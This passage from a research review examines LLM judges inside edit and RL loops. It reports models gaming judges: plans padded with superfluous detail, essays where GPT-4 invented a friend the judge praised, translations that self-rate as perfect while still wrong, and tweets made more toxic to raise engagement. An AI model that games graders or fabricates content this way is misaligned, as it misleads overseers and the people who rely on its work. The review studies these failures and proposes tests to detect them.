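After training, 25 machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing the trained model's plans with the original model's. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average score they gave rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. Where all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for two.

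The improvement was uneven. The trained model's plans won 77.1% of comparisons on meeting the stated requirements and 72.5% on soundness, but only 43.7% on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility. The judge had missed part of this problem during training, when its grades for cost-efficiency rose while those from Claude 4 Sonnet, the reference judge, fell. The two judges' overall scores also began to diverge after about 120 training steps. Later plans contained superfluous details that may have fooled the weaker judge, so Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100. The experts rated only the written plans, which nobody carried out.

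Human readers have also confirmed gains in fiction. Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a frozen copy of itself as the judge, comparing stories in pairs and adding a new criterion every 100 steps. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. When the judge instead scored stories on a scale using a fixed rubric, the reward climbed almost to the maximum, but GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's only 57.5% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the run with changing criteria. Pan and colleagues found that human scores also rose, without training, for essays that GPT-4 revised in an edit loop.

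Critics can accept all of these gains, because their theory predicts an early rise. Goel and colleagues stopped near the point where their two judges' scores diverged. When Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion at a time, the stories' overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined, although scores on the criterion itself kept improving. In later work at Scale AI, the company behind "Rubrics as Rewards", a policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain after the peak (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). The evidence supports optimising for a while, but the developer still has to find out when to stop.

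### The human alternative

Human experts, the alternative that critics of LLM judges often have in mind, disagree a great deal with each other. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) studied 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, the main reviewing platform for computational linguistics, and found a correlation of 0.264 between the overall scores that different reviewers gave the same paper. For ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, it cites correlations of 0.137 in one sample and 0.180 across all reviews. When another conference, NeurIPS, sent papers to two separate committees, each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

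*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.15 between AI reviewers' scores and human scores, but human reviewers at ICLR agree with each other about as weakly. By this measure, replacing a human reviewer with an AI one would barely change the level of agreement.

But human disagreement shrinks with averaging. If single reviewers' scores have a correlation r, the average of k reviewers should have this correlation with the average of another k:

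kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaging three reviewers raises the correlation from r = 0.264 to about 0.52. Averaging AI reviewers helps less because they share errors. Their scores correlated at 0.49 with each other, far more than with human scores, so a panel of them can agree on something that human readers don't see.

Average human scores also predicted acceptance better than AI scores did. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compared the two on 8,015 papers, using a statistic that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Human scores reached 0.822 and AI scores 0.710. The comparison is biased towards the human scores, because conferences use the human reviews to decide which papers to accept.

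Optimisation can exploit human graders as well. The best-known experiment is now dated, and its evidence has weakened. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward that imitates human ratings. They gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After training, people's approval of the models' output rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but its correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 points for the stories and 18 for the programs.

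Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code, in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The training software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward answers that sounded right but couldn't check whether they were. They re-ran one of the three set-ups with a newer model and full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with the stories cut as before, accuracy stayed close to guessing. They did not repeat the study with human graders. In a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend the set-up as realistic, arguing that training software often shortens texts and busy graders don't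 read long sources.

Chandna and his co-authors still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products. But their re-run makes the original experiment weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The re-run is also mildly encouraging for LLM judges, because the same kind of reward produced a large real gain once the grader could see what made an answer correct.

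The faults of human graders do not make an LLM judge any better, but they do affect what counts as an outside check. A person who skims an optimised essay for three minutes may fall for the same padding as the judge, so the 45 minutes that Goel and colleagues allowed their experts are an important part of their evidence.

### When a gameable rule still rewards real work

Teachers set exams that students can game, and many students study anyway. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when a scoring rule can lead students to study even though they could game it. In their model, a student divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities to maximise their grade. The teacher sees only the results, such as scores on separate criteria, and decides how to combine them into a grade.

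Suppose an LLM judge scores an essay for coverage and for use of evidence. The student can study the topic, pad the essay with filler, or cite books that she hasn't read. One hour of each adds these points:

| One hour of | Coverage | Evidence | Grade if each counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Padding | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Citing unread books | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

If only one criterion is graded, a trick earns more than studying, so a teacher who grades only coverage will get padding. With equal weights, studying earns the most because it is the only activity that improves both scores. If coverage has weight w and evidence has weight 1 − w, an hour of studying earns 2 points, padding earns 3w, and citing unread books earns 3(1 − w). Studying is best whenever w is between one third and two thirds.

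The general condition concerns substitution. To match the effect of one hour of study, the student would need two thirds of an hour of padding and two thirds of an hour of false citation. That adds up to 80 minutes, so cheating saves no time. For any activity j, Kleinberg and Raghavan define

κ = the smallest total of y₁ + y₂ + … such that, for every criterion i, α₁ᵢy₁ + α₂ᵢy₂ + … ≥ αⱼᵢ

αₖᵢ is how much an hour of activity k contributes to criterion i, and yₖ is the non-negative amount of time the student moves into activity k. κ is never above 1, because the student can always replace an hour of studying with an hour of studying.

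They prove that if κ = 1, some weighted sum of the criteria makes it optimal for the student to spend all their time on activity j. If κ is below 1, the student will spend no time on activity j under any rule that never lowers a grade for better scores on the criteria. A weighted sum works whenever any such rule does, so more complicated rules don't help. The result holds for any amount of time and allows for diminishing returns, although both affect which weights work.

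So a rule that can be gamed can still reward honest work, as long as that work satisfies several criteria at once. This is a better defence of rubrics than claiming that nobody can cheat on them. But it could fail when the writer is a language model. If a model makes both tricks fast enough to earn 5 points an hour, matching an hour of study takes only 48 minutes, so κ is 0.8 and no weighting of the criteria will get the student to study.

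Each new trick gives the writer another option, so it can lower κ but never raise it. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the teacher knows all the options and what each one earns, but a long search against a judge can find options that nobody knew about. Some edit loops start at a disadvantage because the writer cannot look anything up. If the judge's feedback is that the text needs more evidence and the writer has none, the writer can only invent some or make the existing evidence sound more impressive. Giving the writer real material, such as the applicant's full CV, makes an honest improvement possible.

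### The claim that defenders make

The strongest results come from people who limited the optimisation and checked it. These results support only a modest claim, that a few rounds of optimisation against a strong judge will usually improve the work if somebody checks the result with a grader that wasn't used in the optimisation.

"A few rounds" has no fixed meaning. The peaks at around 100 steps come from RL runs on small models, so they don't show how many times a person can safely revise one letter. A stronger judge appears to allow more optimisation. When Mahmoud and colleagues used one for training, HealthBench scores were still rising at the end of the run.

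Outside checks don't have to be perfect either. When a panel of frontier models compared the research plans, its majority verdict agreed with the experts' with a kappa of only 0.297. That is too low to trust the verdict on a single plan, but verdicts over hundreds of plans are still informative. For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful judge as a stand-in for the truth, though their own remedy is to add a debating opponent.

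That suggestion works only while there is a judge more powerful than the model being trained. Goel and colleagues could monitor a 30-billion-parameter model with Claude 4 Sonnet and save the human experts for the end. They acknowledge that a developer training a frontier model would need experts for the earlier checks too. Their single comparison of two models took 225 hours.

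## What the two sides disagree about and how to test it

Critics and defenders of LLM judges still disagree about five questions:

1. Do ordinary edit loops raise scores by more than chance?
2. When scores rise, does quality rise?
3. Does a stronger judge end the problem or only slow it?
4. Can a rubric be complete enough?
5. Does changing the grading procedure help?

### What each side predicts

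Critics expect edit loops to raise scores easily, even if the writer is allowed to change only the wording, because the writer can learn from the judge's comments what will score well. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, one automatic rewrite of each of 60 conference papers raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Defenders expect a large rise only where the writer has something real to add. Many reported gains may also be noise, which would weaken both sides' cases.

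The two sides disagree partly about what "quality" means. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* treats its rewrites as gaming because they contained no new experiments and mostly changed the style, for example by adding words such as "robust". A defender can answer that making a paper clearer makes it better. Hatzel and colleagues leave the question open for their own edits, some of which reorganised the text. If quality means sound science, rewording can't raise it. But wording is a large part of what an employer assesses in a cover letter, so the same kind of edit could be a real improvement there.

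Defenders expect a stronger judge to make so few exploitable errors that the remaining ones hardly matter. Critics expect a stronger judge only to delay the decline in quality under repeated editing, especially as the writers become stronger too. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger judge reduced exploitation but did not end it, which fits both predictions.

On rubrics, defenders argue that a list of criteria only has to cover what usually goes wrong, and that developers can add to it. Critics reply that work will get worse in whatever way the rubric omits, even if the judge applies every criterion perfectly. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write follow-ups to scientific papers, measured how much a careful rubric omits. Scientists edited and approved the criteria before they saw any of the agents' papers, then read some of those papers and criticised them:

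| What the experts were asked about | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its stated goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

One expert complained that the papers "do not tell a story", which no criterion covered. Another objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method. Two criteria covered this, but the judge passed the paper on both because it included comparisons with earlier work. The rubric did well on the requirements it was written for and worst on scientific merit, which an author would most want to improve.

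Proposed changes to the grading procedure include replacing criteria during training and adding criteria that penalise known tricks, both of which Wang and colleagues mention as ways to reduce hacking. Defenders hope such changes will be enough, while critics expect each to close one loophole and leave others open. There is too little evidence to settle this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, only seven of which had tested a defence against exploitable errors during RL, each on one task or a few models.

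### How unstable a single grade is

Hatzel and colleagues measured how far scores move without any edit. They had four models with downloadable weights review 984 papers, three times with each of five prompts, and give an overall score from 1 to 5. The three scores were not all the same for 40.5% of papers, and for 22.1% the highest and lowest were more than half a point apart.

These averages combine very different rates. Llama-3.3-70B gave differing scores to only 8.8% of papers with one prompt, while Qwen3.6-35B did so for 84.7% with another. The model and prompt later used in the edit loop gave differing scores to 79.1% of papers, although the spread exceeded half a point for only 20.1%.

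Steadiness does not guarantee that a judge is good. Of the four models, Llama was the steadiest but had the weakest correlation with human scores, while Qwen was the least steady but had the strongest.

Pairwise verdicts vary too. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested three judges, running each three times on pairs of chatbot conversations. The most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of pairs. Developers often try to prevent this by fixing the exact model version and setting its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) did both with GPT-4.1 as the judge, comparing two models' answers to 500 prompts. Rerunning the comparison changed the verdict (a win for either model or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts. The changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100.

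In Yorke's results, the outcome changed most often on close calls. It changed for 43.4% of the prompts that the judge had called a tie in a separate run, but for only about 5% of those with the clearest winners. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found that four judges at temperature zero changed between 0.13% and about 10% of their verdicts. On the items where the main judge's verdict ever changed, the rate was about 40%. This is a problem for edit loops, because successive versions of one letter are usually close calls.

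LLM judges grade more consistently when the questions are narrow. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual lists, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same score in all five runs for 86 to 90% of answers. When the same model reviewed whole papers for Hatzel and colleagues, its three scores differed for 17 to 74% of papers, depending on the prompt. But an overall grade built from narrow questions can still vary. In *Into the Unknown*, a paper had to satisfy every relevant criterion to pass each stage, so one changed answer could change the grade. Claude Opus 5.5 answered individual criteria more consistently than GPT-6 Astra did, yet it gave the same overall grade in all four runs for only 57.7% of papers, compared with 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

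A high reliability figure can also mislead. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.99 out of 1 for a judge that graded 435 students' exams four times on 28 yes-or-no criteria, but only 49% of students got the same total every time. The figure was high because it compares the noise with the differences between students, which were large. Two drafts of one letter differ much less, so noise that barely affects a class ranking can hide the effect of an edit.

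### How chance picks a winner

An edit loop that returns its highest-scoring version favours versions that were graded too high by chance, just as best-of-n selection does. Suppose the loop produces eight equally good versions of a cover letter, and the noise in the judge's grades has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of eight draws from a bell curve is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's grade is on average 1.42 × 0.5 ≈ 0.7 points too high.

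Averaging several gradings of each version reduces the error, because the standard deviation of an average of k independent gradings is 0.5/√k:

| Gradings of each version | Total gradings | Winner's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 128 | 0.18 |

Regrading only the winner and discarding its old score takes less grading, and on average it removes the whole 0.7 points. A single new score can still be off by half a point, so a few are better than one. But the writer has to accept the result, because regrading until a high score comes up would again pick the luckiest grade.

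Chance can also raise scores at the start of the loop if people revise mainly the letters that scored badly. A letter that deserves a 6 will score 5.5 or lower about one time in six, and those low scores average 5.24. The next score will average about 0.76 points higher, even if nobody changes a word. To avoid counting this as improvement, the writer needs to regrade the first draft as well as the last.

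### Five tests for a higher score

Hatzel and colleagues ran a regrade control by reviewing each unedited paper ten times, to match their ten rounds of editing. The last score was higher than the first for 27% of papers, lower for 28% and equal for 45%. The 36% of papers that scored higher after ten rounds of superficial editing should therefore be compared with 27%, not with zero. The control matters less for an average over many randomly chosen papers, because lucky and unlucky grades cancel out. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the average rise of 0.45 points in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, but the control cannot rule out bias.

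Giving only the final version to a new copy of the judge model tests whether the score depends on the history of the edits. A judge that has seen its own earlier comments may raise the score because the writer followed them, even if the text is no better. If the new copy gives a lower score, the history was probably inflating the original one. In Pan and colleagues' essay experiments, the severity of the reward hacking depended on how much history the judge and writer shared. However, the new copy has the same biases as the original, so the test does not control for them.

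A judge trained by a different developer can reveal biases peculiar to the first judge. It should grade both the first and last versions, since judges differ in severity. The comparison also needs many texts, because two judges often disagree about a text that nobody has optimised. Yorke found a weighted kappa of 0.44 to 0.55 between judges from different companies, compared with 0.76 between reruns of GPT-4.1.

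If a gain appears only with the original judge across many texts, it is probably exploitation. A gain that other judges confirm is weaker evidence of quality, because judges from different companies share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that were each 91 to 93% accurate. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel provides with the formula

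effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges from seven families, r was 0.391, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models, but their mixed panel of 11 was slightly less accurate than the three strongest models alone. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy whose answers fooled both the judge that trained it and the stronger judge that was supposed to catch the hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three frontier models from different families, but call it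 a "stronger reference, not ground truth".

Rewording a text without changing its content tests whether its score depends on presentation. A developer can reword an ordinary text to see whether its score rises, or an optimised one to see whether its gain disappears. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a model trained against a scorer of reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward when its answers were rephrased. The other 57% did not depend on the exact wording but could still reflect another bias. The test is also less useful when good wording is part of the task, as in a cover letter.

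Keeping the content fixed during editing is hard. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* calls its rewrites cosmetic but found that some of them added interpretations the experiments didn't support. Hatzel and colleagues used a second model call to check that each edit was of a permitted type, but they used the same model to edit, check and review.

Blind human grading is the most direct test of whether quality rose. Readers compare the first and last versions in random order, without knowing which is which or how the judge scored them. *Into the Unknown* similarly sent scientists three follow-ups to their own papers in random order, without naming the models that wrote them. Hatzel and colleagues say human reviews of the original and edited papers would be the best experiment, but did not run it.

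Blinded readers can still be careless, and blinding can fail if they recognise a model's style. Small improvements also take many comparisons to detect. If readers truly prefer the revised version 60% of the time, a study needs about 200 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from no preference at the 5% significance level. Goel and colleagues allowed 45 minutes for comparing two research plans, so 200 comparisons at that rate would take 150 hours of expert time.

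## Essays rewritten for a judge that shares the writer's history

In 2024, Pan and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison between an LLM judge inside an edit loop and people grading the same texts. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their numbers are a poor guide to current models. The design is still useful because it can separate score increases caused by the text from those caused by what the judge saw before reading it.

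### How the experiment worked

The team started with 23 personal essays for college applications from a 2019 collection, which was too early for the students to have had help from chatbots. One copy of a model acted as the author and another as the judge. Both received a rubric with four items: style, depth of reflection, details, and conventions (grammar, punctuation and editing). The judge scored each item and the whole essay out of 10, and its prompt included two scored essays as examples of good and weak work.

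The edit loop ran for five rounds, producing six versions including the original. The prompts did not let the loop stop early. They told the judge to suggest improvements even to a good essay, and the author to make real edits instead of copying the text.

The experiment also varied how many previous rounds the author and the judge could see. Each saw either one or three, which gave four combinations. With 23 essays in each combination, every model produced 92 sequences and 460 rewritten versions.

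Pan and colleagues hired 23 human graders, all native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. Three graded each version on the same rubric, without seeing the judge's comments. No grader received two versions from the same sequence. Graders must still have read the same stories repeatedly, since 920 rewrites with three grades each come to about 120 essays per grader, all based on 23 originals. The random assignment should have kept this repetition from favouring early or late versions.

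A fresh judge also graded the essays. It used the same model and rubric but received one essay at a time, and its scores did not affect later drafts.

### What happened to the scores

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores stalled and fell in the last round. The human scores kept rising only for conventions. On the other items, they stopped rising after one rewrite or fell in the last few rounds.

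The gap between the judge's scores and human scores was smaller with GPT-4. Human scores lagged in the middle rounds but rose in the later ones. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to reward hacking. GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as both judge and writer, so the comparison can't show whether a better judge or a better writer made the difference.

The results for visible history were odd. This is how far the GPT-3.5 judge's scores departed from the human ones:

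| Rounds the author saw | Rounds the judge saw | Gap between judge and human scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

So the gap was clear only when the author and the judge saw the same amount of history. But each row is based on only 23 original essays, so a moderate gap could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

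### Two essays, round by round

Pan and colleagues published two complete sequences, one from each model, in which author and judge both saw three previous rounds. In these, the judge also scored originality. The averages of its five item scores were:

| Version | GPT-3.5, essay on leadership | GPT-4, essay on happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| First rewrite | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Second rewrite | 8.6 | 9.2 |
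| Third rewrite | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Fourth rewrite | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Fifth rewrite | 8.0 | 9.8 |

The leadership essay is about a student whose choral speaking team didn't turn up to practice. The judge's first criticisms were that the details were vague and there was too little sensory description. GPT-3.5 reworded the essay, including the storm in its opening, but added little new, and the score for details went from 5 to 8. The judge's next criticism was that the essay didn't reflect deeply enough on what the experience had led to. GPT-3.5 added two general sentences about trust and collaboration, and the score for depth went from 7 to 9.

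For the third rewrite, GPT-3.5 ignored its instructions and returned the second rewrite unchanged. This came close to a control for how much the score varies when the same essay is graded again. The judge lowered its score for depth by one point and for details by two, so the average fell by 0.6 without any edit. For the fourth rewrite, GPT-3.5 deleted the essay's best fact, that the team finished in the top three, and added more general reflection. The average rose by 0.6, which may be noise because it had changed by the same amount without an edit.

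The happiness essay began as a short piece of advice with no personal story. The judge's feedback was to add personal examples. GPT-4 had no information about the student, so it invented a lonely semester "during my college years", although the essay was for a college application. After feedback to add more examples, GPT-4 invented a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer. The judge praised Lisa as a real-world example and gave the essay full marks on every item.

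A student who submitted that essay would be lying to the college. The human graders had little chance of noticing, because they had no original to compare with the rewrite. Some of the later rise in human scores for GPT-4 may reflect invented material too, though two illustrative sequences can't show how common it was. Human grades are the best available check on the judge in this experiment, but they measure how good an essay seems, whether or not it is true.

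### A shared blind spot or a shared conversation

Pan and colleagues suspect that the gap arose because the same model wrote and judged the essays. It would make the same mistakes about what counts as good writing in both roles. Its essays would drift towards exploiting those mistakes, and its grades would not penalise them.

Their own fresh judge is a problem for this explanation. It was also GPT-3.5, so it should have had the same blind spot and overrated the same essays. Instead, its scores stayed close to the human ones. Its role becomes clearer if the gap is split in two:

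(loop judge − human) = (loop judge − fresh judge) + (fresh judge − human)

Each term is a difference between two scores for the same version of an essay. The loop judge and the fresh judge are the same model reading the same text, so a consistent difference between their scores has to come from the loop judge's history. The difference between the fresh judge's scores and the human graders' scores includes the effect of any blind spot that the text exploits. With GPT-3.5, this difference stayed small, which suggests that much of the rise came from what the loop judge had seen and not from the essays. This is an inference from the published results, as Pan and colleagues conclude only that the loop itself is critical, since using an LLM judge does not by itself produce the gap.

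The judge's comments on the leadership essay fit this reading. Four consecutive responses repeat, word for word, a sentence praising how clearly the essay presents the student's changing view of leadership. After the author added the two general sentences about trust and collaboration, the comments also praised the essay for now including the "deeper reflection" requested one round earlier.

However, the amount of history the judge saw can't be the whole explanation. There was a clear gap when the judge and the author each saw one round, but not when the judge saw three and the author saw one. Pan and colleagues offer a second hypothesis that fits better. As the shared conversation grows, the instructions that distinguish author from judge make up less of each prompt, and the two may start to misread the rubric in the same way. If so, the misreading comes from the shared conversation, and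 a fresh copy of the model wouldn't have the same blind spot. The experiment does not test this directly.

The fresh judge's closeness to the human graders is also only limited evidence that it recognises quality. Human scores for the GPT-3.5 essays changed little, so a judge that gave every essay a 7 would stay close to the human average. A stronger test would check whether the fresh judge and the human graders agreed about which individual rewrites improved on their originals.

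### Other experiments on what a judge has seen

Showing a judge the earlier draft is not enough to raise its score for the revision by much, at least for short answers. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) had six models score model-revised answers to 500 questions, with and without the revision history. Seeing the history raised the average score for four judges and lowered it for two, and no change exceeded 0.3 points. ChatGPT's average fell from 5.23 to 4.94. Besides earlier drafts, the judge in the essay loop saw its own comments and scores, often from several rounds.

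Earlier scores have a larger effect, but it can be in the opposite direction. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random from scores below 4. Seven of the eight models then graded the same texts lower on average, by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. The researchers also tried warning GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier scores on one text, and the drop was no smaller.

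Earlier scores in an edit loop are usually lower, so this kind of anchoring should slow the rise and can't explain why the essay judge's scores climbed. The experiment confirms that a judge can grade an unchanged text differently because of what else is in its prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test high earlier scores, which might help keep a grade up once it has risen.

Judges also tend to grade work more generously when it appears to be their own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that a model often rated the same output more favourably when it appeared in the model's own earlier turn than when a user presented it. Simply telling the model that it had written the work made little difference.

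### Self-bias without a long history

Scores can also inflate when the judge sees only the latest draft. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied loops in which one model wrote, criticised and revised its own output for up to ten rounds. They measured self-bias, the average amount by which a model overrates its own work:

self-bias = average of (the model's score − the true score)

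Most of their work was on translation into English from languages such as Yoruba. A perfect translation scored 0, and each minor error took off one point and each major error five, down to a minimum of −25. They mainly measured the true score by automatically comparing each translation with a correct one, and one graduate student checked a sample by hand. By the student's scores, GPT-4's self-bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points over ten rounds, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. None of the three models' translations measurably improved.

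One Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 translated it as a sentence about four rats without diabetes that had developed the disease. Two revisions changed "at this point" to "currently" and then "presently", and "said" to "clarified" and then "elaborated", but the translation still referred to rats. GPT-4's score for its own translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was −11 at both the start and the end.

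A plausible cause here is a blind spot in the model, because a model that misunderstands a Yoruba sentence when translating it will probably also misunderstand it when judging the translation. Essay editing has no foreign text to misread. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase 100 translations from a separate system in their own style. All three graded the paraphrased versions more generously, even though the quality had mostly fallen.

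Another cause was selection, because the loop kept a revision only if the model's own score had risen. Selection also increased self-bias without any revision. LLaMA2-7B's self-bias was 8.8 points for a single translation and 20.9 when it chose the best of 32 by its own scores. The essay loop replaced every draft whether or not its score had risen, so selection cannot explain the gap that Pan and colleagues found.

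In the translation loops, automatic measures of fluency and clarity rose but accuracy did not change. Similarly, the human graders of the GPT-3.5 essays saw lasting gains only in grammar and punctuation. Xu and colleagues also tried a better-informed judge, a separate scoring model that could see the correct translation but told the writer only the location, type and severity of each error. With that feedback, GPT-4 got the mice right in one revision and their age in the next, and the human score rose from −11 to −1. GPT-4 could evidently do better, but its own feedback had not identified the right errors.

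### When the score is right but something else gets worse

An edit loop can also achieve its stated goal while causing harm elsewhere. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that looks at its previous tweets and makes them more controversial to increase engagement on Twitter. This raises engagement but also increases toxicity.

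This differs from the essay experiment, where the judge misjudged the quality that the rubric described. Here the engagement measure may already be accurate, so improving it would do nothing about the toxicity, because nothing measures the harm. The invented friend in the happiness essay is partly a similar case, since the rubric included an item for vivid details, which GPT-4 supplied, but no item for whether they were true.

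### No repetition with current models

Nobody appears to have repeated the essay experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. A replication would need a judge that shares the writer's history, a fresh judge and human graders, all scoring the same sequence of essays. Several later studies include some of these.

*Specification Self-Correction* (2025) also calls the problem "in-context reward hacking", but it starts with a deliberately flawed rubric, such as one that rewards an irrelevant keyword. The essay graders and the essay judge worked from the same ordinary rubric.

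*Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) has the most similar set-up. An editor model scores each draft of a story with its previous evaluation in the prompt. Average scores rose for all five editor models. With the smallest, Gemma 2 2B, they rose from 74% after the first loop to 91% after the last. One would expect this rise given GPT-3.5's history, but better stories would also raise the scores, so the editor's scores alone don't show whether the stories improved.

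In *LLM Review* (2026), models revise creative writing after blind peer review. Human graders and an LLM judge scored the results from 0 to 5 on five qualities, and their average scores differed by at most 0.018 points on each. Revising with a model's feedback therefore doesn't always make an LLM judge's scores diverge from human ones. The writer in that comparison was a small Llama model, so the result may not hold for a current one.

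The most recent related study, *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), used newer models and graded data science projects instead of essays. Average scores rose from 59% to 76% over three rounds. The first round of feedback accounted for 13 of those 17 points, but without GLM-5.3 Flash and Haiku 4.5 it added only 7. Part of the total rise came from fixing faults that had set a whole project's score to zero, since one such fix can restore many points at once. The study also had six other models grade the first and final versions, and compared the results with two rounds of revision without feedback. The essay experiment had no such comparison, so it can't show whether GPT-3.5's later rewrites got worse because it was following the judge or because it was told to keep editing.

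## Research papers revised for AI reviewers

Five studies from 2026 tested newer models on research papers instead of essays. In each, a model revised papers to get better assessments from an AI reviewer, an LLM judge that writes a peer review and usually gives a score. One edit loop barely changed the scores, while another raised them by more than a point out of ten without changing any experiments.

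Authors have a reason to revise their papers for AI reviewers, because conferences have begun to use them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference that reviewed papers in late 2025. Every paper that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review, 22,977 in all, each costing less than a dollar. In a voluntary survey, respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors, but found them more likely to overemphasise minor issues. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. Only 13.8% of the committee members who answered said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper.

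Authors had little to gain from pleasing that system because it gave no score, but they have more to gain where an AI score affects the outcome. At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written by AI, three language models reviewed each submission and human experts looked at those that scored above 4, according to *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). AI scores also reach ordinary conferences unofficially. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that detection software classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. An author who expects an AI reviewer can run a similar one before submitting and revise the paper until its score goes up.

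### A loop that barely moved the scores

Hatzel and colleagues ran the simplest version of the loop on their 984 papers. In each round, Qwen3.6-35B reviewed the paper and scored it from 1 to 5, in half-point steps. The same model then chose one kind of edit, such as clarifying an existing point or reorganising a section, and used it to address one of the criticisms. If the edit failed an automatic check, the paper stayed unchanged for that round. After ten rounds, the researchers compared the last score with the first.

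The papers were revised under three sets of instructions. The first allowed only superficial edits. The second, the default, was adapted from a prompt in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* and neither forbade nor encouraged deeper changes. The third simulated an author who wants the paper accepted by any means, including making up results.

| Instructions to the editor | Score rose | Stayed the same | Fell | Effect size (d) |
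|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited paper regraded) | 27% | 45% | 28% | −0.03 |
| Superficial edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% | 0.20 |
| Default | 31% | 44% | 25% | 0.07 |
| Fabrication allowed | 36% | 36% | 28% | 0.10 |

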